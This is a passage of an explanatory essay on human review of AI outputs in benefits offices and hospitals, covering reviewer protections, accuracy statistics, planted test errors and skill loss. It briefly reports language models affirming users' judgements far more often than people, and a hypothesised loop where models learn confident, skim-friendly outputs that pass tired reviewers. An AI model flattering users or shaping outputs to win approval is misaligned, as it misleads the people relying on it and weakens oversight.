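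Time credit means counting a 15-minute dispute as ten drafts instead of one. The credit must depend on the difficulty of the case, not on whether the caseworker accepts or rejects the draft. Otherwise the office would reward people for disagreeing. Supervisors can check a few claimed cases to discourage abuse.

A ban on override quotas should cover minimums as well as maximums. A caseworker who must reject at least 3% of drafts will find some to reject just to meet the quota. The committee can still monitor the override rate for the whole office, because nobody's appraisal depends on it.

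### Does this protect bad judgement?

Some people who disagree with AI are wrong, and protecting them could put patients and claimants at risk. In the invented office, 19 of the reviewers' 55 daily rejections are mistaken. Frequent overriding can also be a sign of exhaustion. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a 2025 survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, found that the intention to override was most strongly associated with alert fatigue. The third of nurses who most resisted the AI also felt least safe speaking up in their teams. Because the survey measured everything at one time, it can't show whether feeling unsafe made nurses resist the AI or resisting it made them feel unsafe. It also asked about intentions, not actual overrides. Still, it suggests that a hospital with many overrides shouldn't assume its nurses feel free to speak up.

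An employer shouldn't punish a reviewer for an honest disagreement based on the evidence they had. It can still act against a reviewer who rejects drafts without opening the file, or who keeps making an error that a colleague has already explained. Where a mistaken override could cause serious harm, for example by withholding urgent treatment, a second clinician should look at the case before the override takes effect. This helps protect the patient without making the first clinician afraid to disagree.

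California's bill AB 2575 would have banned retaliation against health workers solely for overriding an AI's output or for relying on it, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It would also have restricted the argument that a worker's failure to override the AI frees other defendants from liability, according to a CalMatters summary.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. The physician Azra Bihorac writes in Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) that he objected because the state's Labor Commissioner would have to decide clinical questions beyond the office's expertise. On the same day, Newsom announced that he had signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. Clinicians in California therefore have a stronger claim to their own judgement, but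 these bills give them no new protection if they use it to disagree with a system their employer has bought.

The governor's objection is fair, but splitting the decision could address it. Clinical peers could decide whether the override was reasonable, and the Labor Commissioner could decide only whether the employer had punished the worker despite their finding. A US Senate bill, S.2997, would also protect health workers who override or challenge AI, according to congress.wiki. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in their union contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

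### Feedback on mistaken overrides

Reviewers who never hear about their mistaken overrides can't learn from them, but telling them only "your override was incorrect" teaches them to override less. Suppose a caseworker overlooked a note at the bottom of a payslip that the employer pays a week late, thought a week's wages were missing, and rejected a correct draft. The person giving feedback should first show the file without the outcome and ask what the caseworker saw. Then they can point out the note, and both can consider whether the screen should have displayed it.

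Teams can discuss cases once a fortnight with the names removed. Each session should include a mistaken override, a false acceptance and a good catch. If managers bring only mistaken overrides, staff will conclude that managers want them to accept the AI's output. People in a small team will recognise their own cases anyway, so it helps if the most senior person starts with one of theirs.

Managers should be careful with individual reviewers' scores. About 35% of the office's rejections are mistaken. If all eight reviewers were equally good and an auditor checked ten rejections from each, a given reviewer would have about a 9% chance of six or more being mistaken, and there would be about a 53% chance of this happening to at least one of the eight. A manager who acted on every such result would often criticize reviewers for results that were due to chance. It is better to check another 30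 of that reviewer's rejections first, and to have someone who doesn't write their appraisal discuss the result with them.

### Relationships around the loop

All these measures depend on people talking to each other. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of oversight depends more on human relationships than on the match between one person and one machine. On this view, nurses develop and use their expertise through conversations with colleagues, developers and patients, so an AI system can weaken oversight by making those conversations rarer. A confident risk score gives a professional less reason to ask a colleague for advice. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Someone who gets used to that much agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to accept.

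This is a theory, and Banks doesn't test whether closer relationships lead to fewer errors. They can also lead to more, because it is awkward to contradict a friend, and second readers in breast screening seem to copy some of the first reader's decisions. But the theory fits Hart's case well. His refusal protected the patient because a doctor was near enough to hear it and willing to listen to a nurse.

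It also explains part of what went wrong in Poland. A job seeker who could see the questionnaire might have told the adviser that an answer was wrong. The adviser could then have taken a specific error to the manager, which is easier to defend than a personal doubt about the algorithm.

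## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers add anything?

To judge its reviewers, an organisation needs to know how often the AI is right when working alone, how often people are right when working alone, and how often the two are right when working together. If it has only the combined figure, it can't tell whether the accuracy comes from the reviewers or the AI.

The invented benefits office already has two of these figures. Its quarterly audit found errors in 3.0% of the AI's drafts and 2.1% of decisions after review, so reviewers removed more errors than they added. The office can get the missing figure, the error rate of staff working without the AI, from their monthly practice morning. Eight caseworkers each making three decisions an hour for three hours would make 72 decisions, or 216 in a quarter. If auditors found 11 of those wrong, the estimated unaided error rate would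 be about 5%, although the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%.

The comparison has to include time, because a decision made by hand takes 20 minutes and a quick review takes 86 seconds. The cases also need to be similar, because caseworkers will look better than they are if managers save easy cases for the practice morning. Auditors shouldn't know which decisions involved the AI.

### Two standards of success

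Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. One requires people and AI together to do better than the AI alone, and the other requires them to do no worse than people without AI. The doctors in the heart sound experiment did worse than the AI while it was reliable, and once it began to fail, they did worse than they would have done without it.

The same review can meet one standard but not the other. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first unaided and then after seeing an AI's answer and its sources. The study's counts of who was right at each step also show how the AI scored on its own.

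| | Right answers out of 736 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians with AI | 608 | 82.6% |
| AI alone | 644 | 87.5% |

Physicians got 87 more answers right with the AI's help than they had alone. But if they had accepted everything the AI proposed, they would have got another 36 right.

The right standard depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. If a doctor must make the decision either way, the alternative to a doctor with AI is a doctor without it, and these physicians clearly benefited from having it. If an office is deciding whether to keep paying eight reviewers, the alternative is the AI alone. An organisation that picks the wrong standard can justify almost any arrangement, because poor reviewers will do better than unaided people if the AI is good enough, and almost any reviewer can do better than a terrible AI.

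A stronger model is also harder for reviewers to outperform. The physicians saw answers from Llama 4 Scout, a freely downloadable model. GPT-5, using the same method of looking up sources, correctly answered 93% of a larger set of dermatology questions.

Both standards give every error equal weight. A review that slightly lowers overall accuracy could still be worth keeping if it prevents the few mistakes that would kill someone or make them lose their home, so auditors should record the harm each error would have done.

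### What happens when researchers compare all three

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the main early evidence. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which tested older kinds of AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. A difference of 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

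The result depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds in pictures. People were 55% accurate on the hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI, though they didn't test this.

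Newer models haven't changed the overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results varied widely, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also excluded papers that hadn't passed peer review, which probably left out many tests of the latest models.

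Trials with doctors had similar results. Sánchez describes one in which 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a trial on treatment decisions in which GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

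*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested physicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and others who saw it afterwards. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both groups diagnosed better than physicians with ordinary resources, but neither showed a clear advantage over the AI alone. *RareLens* (2026), which tested a model for rare diseases, also found that physicians improved with the model's help but still scored lower than the model alone.

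These tests mostly used written cases in which someone had already gathered the relevant facts. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares such tests to licensing exams, which don't cover the full breadth of practice. GPT-4 was released in 2023, so the gap between doctors and current models on these tests is probably wider.

The experiments may underestimate what reviewers could learn to do. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical participant had no practice and handled 30 cases without learning the right answers. Only ten of the papers included experiments in which participants were told the right answers. Where participants saw the AI's explanations but not the right answers, the human and AI together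 did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone. Where participants saw both, the human and AI together did 0.30 better, although this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit. None of the experiments randomly varied whether people received feedback, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result.

Another option is to let the person and the AI judge separately and combine their answers by a fixed rule. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this raises accuracy, and Berger and colleagues consider the benefit well documented. The method doesn't save reviewers any time, because someone still has to judge every case from scratch. It would suit European mammogram programmes, which already pay two people to read each scan, much better than an office with 2,000 drafts a day.

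### Scoring a reviewer who rejects everything

A reviewer can reach a catch rate of 100% by rejecting every draft. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well a reviewer can tell wrong drafts from right ones and how willing they are to reject drafts.

Suppose three reviewers take the same test, with 50 wrong drafts and 50 right ones in random order.

| Reviewer | Wrong drafts caught | Right drafts rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
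|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely rejects | 30 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Often rejects | 40 | 10 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Rejects everything | 50 | 50 | 0.0 | −2.3 |

The formulas are

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(mistaken override rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(mistaken override rate)].

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher *d′* means the reviewer is better at telling wrong drafts from right ones, and zero means they can't do it at all. A reviewer who rejects everything has a *d′* of zero, despite having the best catch rate. A positive *c* means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before rejecting a draft, and a negative *c* means they need little.

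Because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, the table adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes this correction. It also recommends including statements that are true but surprising, to identify people who reject anything unusual. In the benefits office, that could be a payslip with a large but genuine bonus.

The office also has to decide how to score "ask for help". Counting it as a rejection penalises reviewers for asking when they have reasonable doubts, but counting it as a catch would let someone get a perfect score by escalating every draft. It is best to report these requests separately.

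How ready a reviewer should be to reject depends on how rare errors are and how much harm each mistake does:

evidence needed = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (harm of a mistaken override ÷ harm of a false acceptance).

Evidence against a draft has a strength of 10 if it is ten times as likely to appear when the draft is wrong as when it is right. Suppose 3% of drafts are wrong. If accepting a wrong draft does as much harm as rejecting a right one, a reviewer should reject only on evidence stronger than about 32. If accepting a wrong draft does 20 times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 1.6.

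Even the most skilled reviewer in the table might not reduce errors in a real queue. If the whole office reviewed as that person did, it would catch 36 of the day's 60 errors but spoil about 39 of the 1,940 correct drafts. The estimate of 39 is weak because it rests on one mistake in 50, and the true rate could be well below 1% or as high as 10%. The quarterly audit has a much larger sample of nearly 2,200 correct drafts, of which reviewers spoiled 21, or about 1%. The office should therefore take its rate of mistaken overrides from the audit and use tests mainly to measure the catch rate.

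Where reviewers record a first judgement, the office can also look only at the cases where that judgement differed from the AI's. The dermatology physicians adopted the AI's answer in 64% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own in 65% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting good advice as a hit and accepting bad advice as a false alarm. On that basis, the physicians' *d′* is about 0.7, which means they could tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

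### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded error is a known wrong output placed in the review queue to measure whether reviewers notice it. Airport security has used this idea for more than two decades, under the name threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it pass, a message appears telling them that they caught a fictional threat or missed one. The software removes the picture so that the screener can check the real bag again. The airport learns how many of these threats each person catches, and screeners see threats often enough to remember what they are looking for.

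Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors to test people who oversee AI agents. They call these errors "canaries" and suggest that someone who misses one could be given a break, a change of task or more training.

The airport version is safe because the bomb exists only on the screen. But a false instruction about a patient's medicine can reach the patient, and another computer system can copy it within seconds. A clinic or benefits office would need several protections before it planted test errors in a live queue.

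| What could go wrong | What has to change |
|---|---|
| A planted draft reaches a patient or claimant | Software blocks it after the reviewer presses "send", and a separate check stops anything the block misses |
| A pharmacy or payment system copies a planted fact | Planted cases stay outside the real record and have no link to other systems |
| A real patient waits while the reviewer works on a fake case | Nobody plants errors in urgent queues or during staff shortages |
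| A reviewer acts on the fake problem, for instance by calling a colleague | The screen reveals the test as soon as the reviewer decides or asks for help |
| Someone loses track of a planted draft | A named person accounts for every one each day, and planting stops if any is missing |
| Planted errors enter the audit or the model's training data | The software labels them and leaves them out of both |

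Planted drafts should use invented people or closed cases with the names changed. This works in a shared queue, but a family doctor would notice an unfamiliar patient. For family doctors, a separate session with 20 old messages is safer, although people who know they are being tested will probably try harder.

Each day, reviewing twenty drafts with planted errors would take about half an hour of the benefits office's 48 hours of review time. Over three months, the office could estimate its overall catch rate to within about three percentage points, but each reviewer's only to within about eight. The planted errors should resemble those that audits and appeals have found, including omissions, but they can't show how reviewers would handle a fault that nobody has thought of.

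The office should tell staff that it plants errors in some drafts, but not which ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data in appraisals, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. The office can reduce these risks by publishing only team results and showing each reviewer's score only to that reviewer.

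The office can also look for signs of declining attention without planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers disagree less over time, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these signs proves that reviewers are missing errors, but planting a few would help the office find out.

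### Why review gets worse over the months

Reviewers of a good AI system spend most of their time confirming that nothing is wrong, and they rarely find out whether their corrections made any difference. Faas and colleagues followed eight statistics tutors for three months as they commented on an AI learning assistant's chats with students, and the tutors had both problems.

After six weeks, tutors described the work as "boring", "tiring" and "tedious". One said the poor reasons for doing it were a bigger problem than the time it took. Tutors had taken the job to help students, and most felt that commenting on old chats had little to do with that.

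In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface. They also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions so that it would keep explanations short and give away less in its hints.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which chats to review | Most tutors liked it, and it made the work more varied |
| A page for sharing interesting chats | It created a sense of community among tutors, but made them more aware of how little contact they had with students |
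| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Tutors found these useful and wanted them more often |
| A button to save chats for later | It got little use, though one tutor saved chats to discuss with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Some tutors could deal with problems more directly, but students couldn't reply |
| One revision of the assistant | It made the purpose of the work clearer, but tutors still doubted that their later comments mattered |

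The interface also couldn't determine what counted as an error. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one chat and the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team or the provider has to decide how the assistant should behave. An organisation needs to make the same decision before it can calculate a catch rate, because it can't count missed errors without defining what an error is.

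The tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks, and the study didn't measure how many errors they caught, so it can't show that bored tutors missed more. But the results suggest that a benefits office should tell reviewers what their corrections changed before it spends money on redesigning the screen.

Careless approvals can also make the AI's later outputs harder to review. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train the next version on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the next version learns to produce more of it. This is a hypothesis, but it is another reason for an office not to train a model on unchecked approvals.

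### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also get worse at the task they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648).

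The study was observational, so patients or working conditions may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to learn, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when the AI was off. Either lost skill or reduced attention would be bad for patients examined without the AI.

A decline like this distorts the comparison between people with AI and people without it. If unaided doctors get worse, doctors with AI can more easily match or beat them, even if patients gain nothing. An organisation should measure unaided performance before it introduces the AI and keep that figure as a reference. It's too late for the invented office to do this, but it can use its practice mornings to check whether its caseworkers are still getting worse.

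Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI to preserve expertise. Learning from the AI does not fully replace this practice. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, but Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn from a system may come to judge it by its own standards.

### Should a person still check every case?

Ben Green doubts that people can provide the oversight that policies demand. He also argues that such policies can legitimise bad systems, because an agency can point to the caseworker who signs each decision instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. He also wants the public to have a say before the system goes live.

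Some doctors share these doubts. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe a thyroid specialist who faces the same dilemma as the radiologists when an AI flags a probable cancer that the specialist thinks is harmless. They argue that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls such oversight more symbolic than protective.

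*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, argues that once AI is consistently better than doctors, doctors who correct it will probably make care worse. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors on the article expect AI to be ready to handle some medical tasks alone by 2030. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, replied that doctors have to stay in the loop and that there is more to practising medicine than performing a diagnostic test.

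The comparisons of people and AI support the article's argument when AI is clearly better at the task and the reviewer has no extra information. They support it less when the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't, as the doctor who asked about pregnancy did. "Medicine" and "benefits" are too broad as categories for this decision, so an organisation would have to compare people and AI separately for each task, and again when the model changes.

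Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight but redesign AI agents around the people who oversee them. Developers would limit what an agent can do without approval, group related actions for review, and build in pauses at consequential steps. Employers would provide breaks and practice, and remove targets that reward fast approval. They argue that better-aligned AI would still need oversight, because no system can avoid failures when its users want conflicting things. They also think training AI on people's preferences could reward fluent, agreeable answers that discourage checking.

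Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Green partly about when an agency should rely on human review. They think good design can make people effective overseers, but much of their evidence concerns individual measures, and nobody seems to have tested the measures together. Green would want evidence that the combination works before an agency relied on it. An office could satisfy both by trying the redesigned review on closed cases and measuring how many errors people catch. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a compatible approach, in which hospitals plan for reviewers' knowledge, time, authority and ability to intervene from the moment they buy a system until they retire it.

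Others defend human decisions for reasons other than accuracy. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. Unlike a model, a caseworker could one day need housing support. Ji (2026) points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that debates about oversight usually concentrate on the professional. For Ji, it also matters whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision, though Ji doesn't argue for a right to a human decision.

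Insisting on human judgement harms more people if it makes decisions less accurate. If it led to ten more wrongful refusals a day, those ten claimants would have good reason to prefer the machine. Even a claimant who values being heard gains very little from an 86-second check by someone they never meet.

If the benefits office found that its quick checks added nothing, it could use the same 48 hours a day to make 144 full human decisions, at 20 minutes each. It would have to tell everyone else that their decision was automated and give them the legal safeguards that apply to automated decisions. Claimants who are ill or struggle with forms may be the least likely to ask for a human decision, so the office shouldn't wait for requests. It could start with the 60 or so people a day who are about to lose a payment, which would take 20 of the 48 hours.
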